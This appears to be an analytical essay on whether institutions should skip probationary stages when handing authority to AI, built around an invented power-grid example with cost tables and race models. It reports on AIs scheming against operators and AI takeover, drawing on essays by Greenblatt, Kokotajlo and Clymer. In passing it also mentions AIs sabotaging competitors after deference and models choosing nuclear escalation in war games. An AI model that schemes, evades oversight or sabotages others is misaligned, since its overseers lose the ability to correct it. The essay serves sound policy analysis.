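# Why institutions may skip stages when handing authority to AI, and whether they can stop themselves

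## What is a staged handover of authority to AI, and what counts as skipping a stage?

A staged handover gives an AI system authority in steps, where each step depends on the system's record at the previous one. Hospitals give new surgeons authority in a similar way. The surgeons first assist, then operate with a senior colleague in the room, then operate alone. The time an AI system spends at one step is called a probationary stage, during which it works with limited, supervised or revocable authority while people look for reasons not to give it more. No government has yet taken an AI system through a full staged handover, so the example that follows is invented.

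Suppose a country wants an AI system to run its electricity grid. Human dispatchers in a control room now keep supply equal to demand from moment to moment by telling power stations to raise or lower their output and by connecting or disconnecting lines. In a bad shortage, they cut off some customers to keep the power on for the rest. The energy ministry draws up five stages for the handover.

1. The AI advises. It forecasts demand and recommends which stations to run, and dispatchers may ignore it.
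2. The AI acts with approval. It writes each instruction, and nothing happens until a dispatcher confirms it.
3. The AI acts subject to veto. Each instruction goes out after ten minutes unless a dispatcher stops it.
4. The AI acts alone within limits. It may adjust output in one region by up to a fixed amount without asking, but it may not disconnect anyone.
5. The AI holds wide authority. It runs the national system, including the choice of who loses power in a shortage, and dispatchers step in only when something has plainly gone wrong.

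Between stages two and three, the default changes from blocking an instruction to letting it through, so at stage three an instruction goes through even if the dispatcher is away from the desk.

The stages are meant to expose faults while they do little harm and are easy to correct. A bad recommendation at stage one wastes a few minutes of a dispatcher's time. The same mistake at stage five could black out a city, and it would be harder to correct because by then the people who used to run the grid have left or fallen out of practice.

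The longer a stage lasts, the more faults it is likely to reveal. If a fault occurs at random, on average once in 200 days, the chance of seeing it at least once in a stage of *n* days is 1 − (1 − 1/200)^*n*, or about 84 per cent for a year and about 36 per cent for ninety days. For a fault that occurs on average once in ten years, even a full year gives only about a 10 per cent chance. The formula can overstate these chances because it assumes that the conditions that trigger the fault can occur during the stage. For example, a trial that runs from April to September cannot reveal a fault that occurs only during a winter peak.

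### Five ways to skip

Skipping a stage means granting the next level of authority, by rule or in practice, before the current stage is complete. The ministry could end a planned one-year veto stage after three months. It could also skip the veto stage entirely by moving the AI straight from needing approval to acting alone, and then nobody would learn how often dispatchers would have used the veto.

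A less visible way to skip a stage is to widen the AI's scope without promoting it. The system officially stays at stage four, but the ministry extends its region to the whole north of the country, then adds the gas network, then lets it buy electricity from abroad. Each extension looks routine, but the record that justified stage four came from one region and one kind of work.

Another case is the emergency exemption. A storm brings down transmission lines, ten minutes becomes too long to wait, and the minister suspends the veto until the crisis is over.

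The last way to skip a stage requires no decision from anyone. At stage two, the AI sends a dispatcher four hundred instructions a shift. They have all been right for months, and she now confirms each one within two seconds. Her approval has become a formality, so in practice the AI acts alone, although the rulebook still puts the grid at stage two. This is arguably worse than an open promotion to stage four, because the AI acts without the limits on region and output that the ministry would have imposed at that stage.

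Shortening a stage, skipping one or declaring an emergency requires a signed order, so a parliament or a court can later ask who did it and why. There may be no such record when the AI's scope gradually expands or when dispatchers approve its instructions without checking them. To detect this, an auditor would have to look at what the AI actually acts on and how often dispatchers refuse its instructions. A low refusal rate is ambiguous, because it could mean either that the system is good or that dispatchers aren't checking. A better test would be to add some deliberately bad instructions to the queue and count how many the dispatchers catch.

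It also matters whether the ministry has lent the authority or given it away. A temporary loan ends on a date set by a sunset clause, or when stated conditions pass, unless someone renews it. A permanent grant continues until someone withdraws it. A loan can become a grant in practice, whatever the order says. If the minister lends the AI full control for the length of a storm, and the grid company dismisses half its dispatchers the following year, too few people remain to take the authority back.

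### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

The five stages describe what the rules permit. In March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposed two terms that better describe what has actually happened. In a *decision handoff*, people let AI make the decisions, even if a person still formally approves them. In a *trust handoff*, people put AI in a position where it could do them grave harm if it chose to, and rely on it not to.

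Both kinds of handoff can be small or large. Kokotajlo made a small trust handoff when he used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write most of a codebase. Anthropic's security tests suggested that the model could have planted vulnerabilities without his noticing, but he judged that it probably would not. He made a small decision handoff when he stopped choosing things like file structures, gave Claude a goal, and pressed a key to accept whatever it proposed unless it was obviously insane.

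His large-scale examples come from *AI 2027*, his group's fictional scenario. In one episode, a company makes a trust handoff to an AI called Agent-4, which runs as many thousands of copies and surpasses people at programming and computer security. Agent-4 helps guard its own network and is given the job of designing its successor, so if it is disloyal, the company is doomed and quite possibly everyone else is too. Another branch of the story shows a decision handoff, in which humans remain formally in charge throughout. An AI called Safer-4 obeys a human Oversight Committee but negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart on its own. The committee could object but no longer bothers, because every time it did so before, the AI patiently explained the committee's mistake and persuaded it.

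One can happen without the other. Kokotajlo compares the situation to a nonprofit's board choosing a chief executive. The board may be certain that a candidate would never lie to it and would leave without resisting if dismissed, but still not want her making the decisions, because her philosophy differs from the board's or she is more willing to take risks.

On the grid, the trust handoff could come surprisingly early. If dispatchers cannot tell a harmful switching order from a sound one, they are trusting the AI from the first day of stage two, because an order that wrecks a transformer does the same damage even if a dispatcher has confirmed it. The decision handoff comes later, when dispatchers stop reading the orders.

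Critics who discussed the proposal with Kokotajlo found both terms imprecise. One pointed out that a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and that workers as a class could expropriate shareholders, yet nobody would naturally say that either group had received a "trust handoff". If the term covers every case where many agents could do harm by acting together, then any automated economy involves one, and people who say "never hand over trust" may not disagree with those who say it is inevitable. The critic also doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that felt like handing over trust, and preferred to ask how much oversight exists, how well designed the checks are, and whether one AI or many competing ones hold power. Another reader suggested adding a category for a president who makes every decision himself but relies on briefings written by an AI, since he has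 arguably handed over a good deal already.

Kokotajlo granted that the terms were hard to measure and said he was somewhat dissatisfied with them, but he denied that they were unfalsifiable. He also wanted them for a practical reason. When he objects that a plan hands over authority to AI dangerously fast, people tend to reply that a human will remain in the loop, which addresses the worry about decisions but not the one about trust.

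This is a good objection to treating either handoff as a single event that historians could date, but it is weaker when the question is about a particular system. Engineers can ask whether anyone would notice a harmful order from a given grid's AI in time, and be able to reverse it, if the AI issued one tonight. The answer will be a matter of degree, but it will still be informative.

The AI Futures Project expects most of the powerful people in charge of AI programmes to trust AI too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits, but to hand over decisions too late, keeping a human in the loop long after that person mostly slows things down. The result might be a period in which superhuman systems run their own data centres and improve themselves, and so could seize power, while people still refuse their help with problems the systems could solve. The group is not confident in this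 view, and it allows that such a period could be sensible if the systems were obedient but had subtly different goals. There is no track record yet to check this forecast against. If it is right, inspectors who count human signatures would not detect the problem during the most dangerous years.

### Partial and full deference

Ryan Greenblatt's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published by Redwood Research, discusses a related handover, in which an institution, typically an AI company, gives AI the work of managing the dangers of AI itself. At one end of his spectrum, the company assumes that the AI may be a saboteur and builds safeguards meant to hold even if it is. At the other end, full deference, the safeguards would no longer stop a hostile system, and the company relies on the AI for everything, including strategy and the design of the AI's successors. At that point, in Kokotajlo's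 terms, the company has handed over both trust and decisions.

Partial deference falls in between. The company might keep weaker safeguards that protect against some kinds of misbehaviour but not the worst, and defer to the AI where its work is hard to check while people do the rest. Or it might defer task by task. The grid operator, for example, could accept the AI's demand forecasts without question while dispatchers keep every decision about disconnecting customers. Greenblatt expects task-by-task deference to become important well before anyone defers fully.

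Even under full deference, he wants some group of humans to remain able to correct the AI, and he wants people to keep the long-run choices, such as how to govern the Earth. The authority is therefore meant to be revocable. But people who have lost the means to control the AI can take that authority back only if the AI cooperates.

Greenblatt also leaves two problems for separate treatment: AI systems that secretly scheme against their operators, and systems that behave differently because they recognise a test. A staged handover would soon have to address both, because a probationary stage could miss them however long it lasted. He writes that in an ideal world there would be ample time at each phase, and the company would need something like a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) before each further gain in capability. He thinks this unlikely and focuses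 mostly on deferring to AI in a rush, which he regards as hugely risky but probably the best strategy available if nobody can secure more time.

### Where things stand in late 2026

The companies that build AI have probably gone furthest in giving it their own work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that AI models now write most of the code at the major AI companies (*Policy on the AI Exponential*, 2026). At Anthropic, Claude made over 90 per cent of the contributions to the codebase in September, according to the company's share-offering documents, as reported by The Straits Times (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

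How much this speeds up the research is less clear. METR, an independent evaluator, studied the question for eleven weeks, using internal data and interviews with about fifteen employees. As Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's central estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it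 could help other developers go faster.

The share of code Claude writes and the speed-up don't measure how much authority it holds. Claude could write 90 per cent of the code whether engineers read every line before accepting it or press a key to accept whatever appears. Engineers who read every line are at stage two, while those who accept code without reading it have left that stage without telling anyone.

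Whether people should hand authority to AI became a public dispute in November. On the 25th, the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The article also cited past remarks by Amodei. In February he had said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" society would really want to turn things over to AI, but he had also said that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

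Rival executives had already taken the opposite position. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote on 22 November that nobody should be comfortable with handing society over to AI. Earlier that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all human agency and control was "a terrible sales pitch".

Amodei answered the Axios report within hours. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He thought the report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a drug. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling the first "a terrible idea". He considered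 the second often but not always desirable. He did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he did not say where the line should fall. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Axios stood by its story and notes that Altman's stated position closely resembled Amodei's.

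*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that it is fair to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and more so from the explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders. The February remark fits Amodei's distinction well enough, since "life-critical cases" can mean tasks. A passage in one of his 2024 essays fits it less well. He suggested, as one possible future, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, which is close to governing.

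The distinction between tasks and political decisions is useful, but it would be hard to apply, as the power grid shows. Balancing supply and demand is a task, but at stage five it includes the political decision of which towns lose power in a shortage. An AI system whose scope widens gradually could start making that decision without any minister deciding that it should.

Many people in the industry seem to expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this a "silent consensus" and rejects it. *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports him telling a Harvard audience that the consensus rests on a shared intuition that the outcome is inevitable, not on agreement that it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes one such person, a builder at a large laboratory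 who did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI but could see no other outcome, and thought it better than everyone dying. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover, though this is one writer's estimate and deserves some caution.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal closer to a schedule. AI companies would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and a company would have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. These thresholds apply to capability rather than authority, but the logic is the same as in a staged handover. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen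 to a company that broke the rules.

Any such schedule will come under pressure from at least three directions. The first is crisis. Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, expects urgent problems to overlap from month to month and much of AI policy to be made during them. In the grid example, the minister suspends the veto during a storm. The second is competition, since OpenAI itself argues that without shared rules, cautious companies will fall behind. The third arises when an AI system plainly does better than the people supervising it. Mills reports that Amodei and others who think like him regard refusing to hand over control at that point as irrational or even unethical, and that they point to self-driving cars. The dispatcher who confirms four hundred correct instructions a shift may well reach the same conclusion from experience, without hearing their argument.

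## When would it make sense to skip a stage?

Suppose the energy ministry has reached the veto stage, which delays every instruction by ten minutes. The stage has a year left, but the minister wants to let the AI act alone now. No rival country is moving faster, and the AI will get the authority in a year anyway if it passes. The minister therefore has to compare the losses from another year of probation with the harm that year would probably prevent.

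Four quantities are enough for a first answer:

- *p* is the chance that the AI has a serious hidden fault.
- *d* is the chance that the rest of the stage would find the fault, if there is one.
- *L* is the loss if a faulty AI gets the authority.
- *W* is the cost of waiting, which here means the blackouts and wasted fuel that the AI would have prevented by acting alone sooner.

Finishing the stage prevents the loss only if the fault exists and the stage finds it, so on average finishing is worth *p* × *d* × *L*. Skipping makes sense only if *W* is greater than that. This assumes that engineers can cheaply repair any fault they find. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and the units could be millions of euros.

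| Situation | *p* | *d* | *L* | Finishing is worth | Waiting costs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm year | 5% | 60% | 1,000 | 30 | 12 | Wait |
| Crisis year | 5% | 60% | 1,000 | 30 | 48 | Skip |
| Crisis outside tested conditions | 10% | 60% | 1,000 | 60 | 48 | Wait |
| Calm year, quickly revocable grant | 5% | 60% | 200 | 6 | 12 | Grant limited authority early |

In the calm year, waiting loses the ministry 12 and gains it 30, so it should wait. In the crisis year, a fuel shortage makes every ten-minute delay more harmful, and skipping the stage becomes the better choice even though the AI has not changed.

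But a crisis often also changes the AI's work. If a storm has brought down half the lines, the AI is now running a network it has never run before, so its record from ordinary days is weaker evidence. If this change doubles *p*, finishing the stage is worth 60, and waiting is again the better choice.

This third result depends on *d* staying at 60 per cent. It might, because dispatchers can see how the AI handles the storm while they still have a veto. If the rest of the stage would take place in a simulator that can't reproduce the storm, *d* might fall to 30 per cent, and finishing would again be worth only 30. The rule would then favour skipping, but the ministry should probably fix the test instead, because it misses the faults the ministry is most worried about. The rule only compares granting authority now with granting it after the stage. Even in the calm year, faults that the stage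 would miss leave an expected loss of 20 after it ends, and whether to accept that loss is a separate decision.

The last row is the most useful in practice. If dispatchers can take back control within minutes, the loss from a fault might be 200 rather than 1,000, and an early grant makes sense even in a calm year. Being able to take back control also helps in the storm, where, with *p* at 10 per cent and *L* at 200, finishing is worth 12 and waiting loses 48. LessWrong's *Handoff* page lists reversibility and scope as dimensions of a handover separate from trust. Making a grant easier to reverse or narrower in scope can reduce *L* without learning anything new about the AI. A minister in an emergency would often do better to look for a grant that someone can withdraw than to argue about whether the AI is ready. The grant does still have to end, though, and emergency powers often outlast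 the emergency.

### What crises, races and good results change

A crisis raises *W*. So does a race, because a rival may gain an advantage during the delay, though the calculation changes again if the rival is reasoning in the same way. Good performance lowers *p*, or at least people's estimate of it. In the calm year, the ministry should skip the stage only if it thinks *p* is below 2 per cent, but in the crisis year that threshold rises to 8 per cent.

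A good record can justify lowering *p*, so not every fall is complacency. But the record is evidence only about faults that the work so far could have exposed. Suppose the ministry starts with *p* at 5 per cent and the AI gets through a period that would have revealed 60 per cent of serious faults. By Bayes' rule, *p* should fall to about 2 per cent. If the period consisted of routine work that would have revealed only 10 per cent of them, *p* should fall only to about 4.5 per cent, even if the AI got thousands of instructions right. A dispatcher who watched all those instructions may well feel that the chance is much lower.

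People also see *W* more easily than *L*. Customers who lose power while an instruction waits for its ten minutes to pass will complain to the minister. The loss from a hidden fault is only a possibility, and if the stage finds the fault, nobody sees the disaster it prevented. In the calm year, the chance that finishing the stage reveals anything is *p* × *d*, or 3 per cent. A minister who correctly decides to wait will therefore have incurred a *W* of 12 and found nothing 97 times out of 100. A minister who wrongly skips during the storm, with *p* at 10 per cent, will avoid disaster at least nine times out of ten. A legislature that judged its ministers by results would mostly reward the wrong ones, which is one argument for attaching a penalty to overrides in advance.

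The people who decide may also bear most of *W* and only part of *L*. If a third of the loss would fall on the ministry and the rest on people it doesn't answer to, finishing the stage in a calm year is worth only 10 to the ministry, so it will skip. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches a similar result for superintelligence. Its author was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even greater risk.

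The sizes of *W* and *L* can also depend on whose lives count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He counts only people who already exist. Nearly all of them will die without radically better medicine, so waiting is very harmful, and he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. If future generations count too, *L* becomes enormous and the case for speed is much weaker. Olle Häggström, who is 58 and counts his own survival to 65 among the things at stake, calls the accelerationist position abhorrent in present circumstances (*Full speed ahead*).

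Bostrom is less opposed to staged handovers than this dispute suggests. According to his abstract, reproduced in *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, the best strategy for many settings of the model is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which keeps a final probationary stage. But he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

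Some people would add the loss of self-government to *L*, whether or not the AI has a fault. An essay from Forethought, a research group, disputes this, arguing that on several plausible views a decision-making system is good because its decisions are good, with or without democratic input. A ministry that accepted this would count less loss from handing over authority early than one that thought citizens had a right to decide who loses power.

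### Greenblatt's case for deferring in a rush

The energy ministry can wait as long as it is willing to pay for the delay. Ryan Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay on deferring to AI is mostly about an AI company that can't, because less careful competitors are a few months behind it and outside dangers are growing while it runs its tests.

His case for full deference replaces *W* with a deadline. If the company has to defer by some date, people can spend the months before it making the AI safer to defer to, or the company can defer early and give the AI more time to deal with the outside dangers. The company should defer when another month of human preparation would reduce the total risk by less than another month of AI work. Greenblatt guesses that AIs given a good start would be more than 90 per cent likely to manage the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month, though he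 puts a question mark after the figure. He expects such AIs might run more than thirty times faster than people, so each copy could do two and a half years of work in that month. This is why he wants the company to spend most of its lead before deferring, which gives the probationary stage most of the time even in a rush.

The case for skipping a stage also depends on what happens if the company holds back. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that deferring now carries a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, but holding back lets a careless competitor defer first, with a 60 per cent chance. Then deferring is better, although no regulator would approve a 40 per cent risk on its own. Greenblatt goes further and says that with little enough time, deferring to AIs that are probably scheming could make sense as a last resort.

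The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the 60 per cent figure, which is the company's estimate of how badly its competitor would behave. The company has every reason to make that estimate high. A roadmap that Greenblatt wrote with Thomas Larsen touches on this problem. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes one option for a responsible leader, which is to stop scaling, let others overtake it, put everything into safety research, and give the results to whoever ends up in front. One argument against this is that the new leader might not use the results, but the roadmap calls that argument "potentially self serving". Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that any chief executive would accept being overtaken, but they think that doing so might look like the obviously moral choice in hindsight.

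Greenblatt himself would much prefer to buy time, and he thinks it unlikely that anyone will be justifiably confident that deference will go well. The roadmap assumes that a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months pauses once its AI is just capable enough to take over the work, then deliberately defers to it. The roadmap warns that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". It recommends the plan only for a company with so little time, and predicts that real companies will do something less reasonable, drifting past the relevant thresholds until people are too slow to follow events.

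More time for safety work might greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes four plans that depend on different levels of political will. Under Plan A, a strong international agreement provides about ten years for safety work. Plan B provides one to three years, and Plan C provides two to nine months, the length of a leading company's head start. Plan D is roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. According to *The current bottleneck is political will*, Greenblatt tentatively estimates the risk of takeover at about 45 per cent under Plan D and 7 per cent under Plan A. These are one researcher's guesses, but if they are even roughly right, moving to a better plan matters more than choosing the best week to defer under a bad one. The AI Futures Project's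 *AI 2040* (2026), the scenario that the roadmap accompanies, recommends that the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed this in the comments on Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026). Kokotajlo had written that, as a first approximation, people should hand over trust only to trustworthy AIs. Greenblatt thought this a poor approximation, because it could well be right to give up control while there was still a serious chance that the AIs were scheming, if the alternatives were worse. Kokotajlo didn't deny this, and his own essay gives the example of an arms race on the brink of world war. But he urged Greenblatt not to normalise the idea, since something isn't reasonable just because people will probably do it.

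They agree on the logic but disagree about what happens when people repeat it. "Skip if the alternatives are worse" is a correct rule, but anyone who wants to skip can claim to satisfy it. Kokotajlo's worry therefore seems a good reason to demand evidence about the alternatives, especially about whether the institution really tried to buy time.

### Does human oversight cost too much time?

The argument for an early handover also relies on the claim that AI could work much faster than people. Some outside dangers, such as a reckless rival's AI, may call for a huge amount of research, negotiation and planning. If this work would take people 25 to 125 years and they had only three months, they would have to go 100 to 500 times faster. AI might manage this by thinking 50 times faster than people and replacing a thousand researchers with a hundred thousand copies, even if having 100 times as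 many workers made the work only ten times faster.

Oversight would then be the bottleneck. If people must do a share *f* of the work at their own speed, the project can go at most 1/*f* times faster, however fast the AI is (Amdahl's law). People can therefore do at most 1 per cent of the work if the project is to go 100 times faster, and at most 0.2 per cent if it is to go 500 times faster. Checking strategy or philosophy can take nearly as long as writing it, so an institution that insists on understanding everything would be far too slow.

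The arithmetic is fine, but nobody has measured the inputs. If the work has to go only ten times faster, people could keep a tenth of it, and good checking tools might be enough. The argument also applies only to work that is both urgent and hard to check. The grid's AI can forecast demand at full speed without anyone deferring to it on which towns to disconnect, and much emergency work is probably more like forecasting. A company that keeps control for another six months might also get lucky, because its rival could run into trouble or governments could step in, while a company that hands control to a scheming AI in the first month loses those chances.

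Amdahl's law is also a reason not to rush to train a more powerful AI before deferring. A company might want to do this so that the work afterwards goes 500 times faster instead of 20. Greenblatt mostly rejects the idea because people would still need at least a few months to make deference safe, and those months are the bottleneck. He prefers to defer to a weaker AI, which is easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. In the decision rule, the weaker AI has a lower *p*, and waiting for the stronger one might both use up the time and raise the risk.

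### Clymer's conditions

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, asks instead when a developer would be safer handing a particular piece of safety work to AI agents than keeping people in charge of it. That piece might be the whole job of making superintelligence safe, or only building a better successor that then takes over the work.

Clymer gives two conditions that are together sufficient. The capability condition is that the agents are better than the people they replace at everything that matters for the task. To check this, researchers would use the agents for several months and test them aggressively. They might also train a model on data that leaves out a recent year of safety research and see whether it could rediscover the results. The trust condition is that the agents are about as safe as they appear, so that their good behaviour in tests continues for the whole task. He expects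 this condition to be harder to verify.

He offers four arguments that a developer could combine to support it:

- The agents are roughly aligned, aren't faking it, and will check one another for drift.
- Even if they are badly misaligned, automated checks and balances stop them from coordinating against the developer.
- Supervised AI research has already examined the decision so thoroughly that more human work would hardly change it.
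- The agents have incentives to behave well, such as rewards for exposing one another.

The third argument, which concerns *d*, is that the developer can stop testing because the rest of the stage would reveal almost nothing. He regards the second argument as a backup and concedes that automated control looks fragile.

The comparison with people is fair because human overseers leak secrets, make mistakes and stop paying attention to alarms. They can also end up approving work without checking it, as the dispatcher did at stage two. In Clymer's example, AI agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, which is the output of about 5,000 people working eight-hour days.

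But if the agents are copies of one model, a single bad argument could persuade all of them at once, which usually doesn't happen with people. Clymer therefore requires that the agents' failures be no more correlated with one another than with people's failures. He also hopes that agents can keep themselves safe through a long series of small changes, but this is more speculative. He compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push, and admits that he doesn't know whether the comparison holds.

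Neither condition involves urgency. A war or a storm doesn't make an AI more capable or more honest, and Clymer says he hasn't done a full cost-benefit analysis. His conditions describe how an AI finishes a stage, so an institution that meets them hasn't skipped one. An institution in a rush would be tempted to drop the months of trial use and the expensive retraining. It would then have to rely on Greenblatt's argument, which requires it to show that the alternatives are worse.

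### Would the AI slow things down afterwards?

An early handover would be much less frightening if progress slowed soon afterwards. In *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, Nardo (2026) argues that this might happen within a couple of weeks, although people usually expect the opposite. An AI that shared human values would be alarmed by the speed of progress. It might also negotiate better than people do, and rivals might trust it more if they could inspect its code. Greenblatt likewise expects AIs to gain time after deference, by making agreements with competitors or sabotaging them. If AIs could do this, the company wouldn't need to secure all the time before deferring to them.

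Nardo adds that things might instead go "wildly, wildly faster". There are several reasons to doubt the hopeful version. A commenter on the essay pointed out that developers train today's AI systems rather than write them line by line, so a model can't read its own weights any better than a person can read their own neurons. A rival who inspected the weights might learn very little.

The company might also refuse to slow down. Greenblatt imagines leaders who would prefer a 90 per cent chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30 per cent chance of an AI takeover, to a 20 per cent chance of building it with no risk of takeover. They could tell the AI to proceed at full speed, and if it still accepts correction, as Greenblatt wants it to, it would presumably obey.

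The little evidence we have from AI behaviour isn't reassuring either. *AI 157 burn the boats* reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic used at least tactical nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time in simulated war games against one another. This is weak evidence about the AIs Greenblatt has in mind, because these were older models playing escalation games, not careful AIs running a company. But it is a reason not to assume that an AI in charge would calm a crisis.

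Nardo also thinks the AIs might hand authority back, either because they conclude that the handover was a mistake or because they find they can't stay trustworthy while doing the remaining work. Nardo considers this likely enough that people shouldn't dismantle their own decision-making institutions in the meantime. Another commenter replied that keeping the institutions wouldn't be enough, because people who only review an AI's proposals lose the ability to produce their own, and their reviews can sound competent long afterward.

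The same problem affects the early limited grant, which depended on dispatchers being able to take back control quickly. With the calm-year numbers, the grant makes sense while *L* is below 400. As dispatchers leave or fall out of practice, *L* could climb from 200 back towards 1,000 with no change in the AI. The ministry therefore has to estimate *L* for the day it would need the dispatchers back, which may be years after the minister signs the order.

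## How does a race change the decision to wait?

Suppose the energy ministry now has a rival. A neighbouring country is taking its own grid AI through the same five stages, and both countries hope to sell their systems to the rest of the region. If one ministry lets its AI act alone while the other is still waiting, the first gains contracts worth 30 and the second loses the same amount. If both skip the stage, or both complete it, neither gains an advantage.

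The remaining numbers come from the calm year in the one-institution rule. A ministry that waits loses 12, and one that skips loses an average of 30 to faults the stage would have found. If only one ministry skips, it ends at 0 because the contracts offset its expected loss, and the one that waited ends at −42. Each cell gives the ministry's result first and its rival's second.

| | Rival waits | Rival skips |
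|---|---|---|
| Ministry waits | −12, −12 | −42, 0 |
| Ministry skips | 0, −42 | −30, −30 |

The ministry does better by skipping whether the rival waits (0 instead of −12) or skips (−30 instead of −42). The rival faces the same payoffs, so both skip and end at −30, although both would prefer the −12 they would get if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides skipping is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can improve its own result by changing its choice alone.

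Without a rival, the ministry would be right to wait, by a margin of 30 − 12 = 18. Although nobody in this example is reckless or confused, the race reverses the decision because the contracts are worth more than 18.

### Changing the payoffs

Fairly small changes to the numbers can produce a different game. Each figure in the table below is the ministry's result, and its rival faces the same choices.

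| Case | Both wait | Only the rival skips | Only the ministry skips | Both skip | What each does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −12 | −42 | 0 | −30 | Skips |
| Each country's faults also cost the other 30 | −12 | −72 | 0 | −60 | Skips |
| The same, with 50 in place of 30 | −12 | −92 | −20 | −100 | Waits |
| One shared disaster costing both 50 | −12 | −92 | −20 | −50 | Whatever it expects the other to do |
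| Large lead, with only 10 to gain or lose | −12 | −22 | −20 | −30 | Waits |

Ministries don't necessarily become more careful when a fault in one country's AI could black out both countries. If faults cost each country 30, sharing the harm makes the outcome twice as bad but doesn't change the incentive, because each ministry still counts only what its own choice adds to its own losses. It starts to wait when that amount exceeds 42, the cost of waiting plus the value of the contracts, so it would wait if faults cost each country 50.

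The decision is different when a disaster would harm both sides and their systems have the same hidden fault, because one system is then enough to cause the disaster and a second adds no risk. A ministry should wait if it expects its rival to wait. If it expects its rival to skip stages, it should skip them too, since the danger already exists and skipping gets it the contracts. It is therefore stable for both to wait or for both to skip.

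A rival determined to race whatever the ministry does changes the ministry's decision only when there is a single shared disaster. In the original case, the ministry would skip anyway. If it faces an added loss of 50 of its own, or has a large lead, it should wait even though the rival won't. Greenblatt's careless competitor is a separate case, because there the company hopes that deferring first will prevent something worse.

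The large lead makes waiting safe because a rival that skips one stage can take only a few contracts. But leads can shrink while both sides wait. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that stop advancing their AI while continuing safety research. The gap in capability stays fixed, but computing power keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster the follower could close the gap if it cheated. In the calibrated example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

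### Racing to the Precipice

The ministries can only wait or skip a stage, but a team building AI can also cut its precautions a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses what happens when several teams do this at once, using a model with four steps.

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
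3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI.
4. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

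Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than watching someone else win. On the other side, the team would have won anyway in 1 out of *n* cases, and in those it has made disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

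or at full safety if that number is above 1. With *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams choose a safety level of one half and face a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Five teams face 80 per cent.

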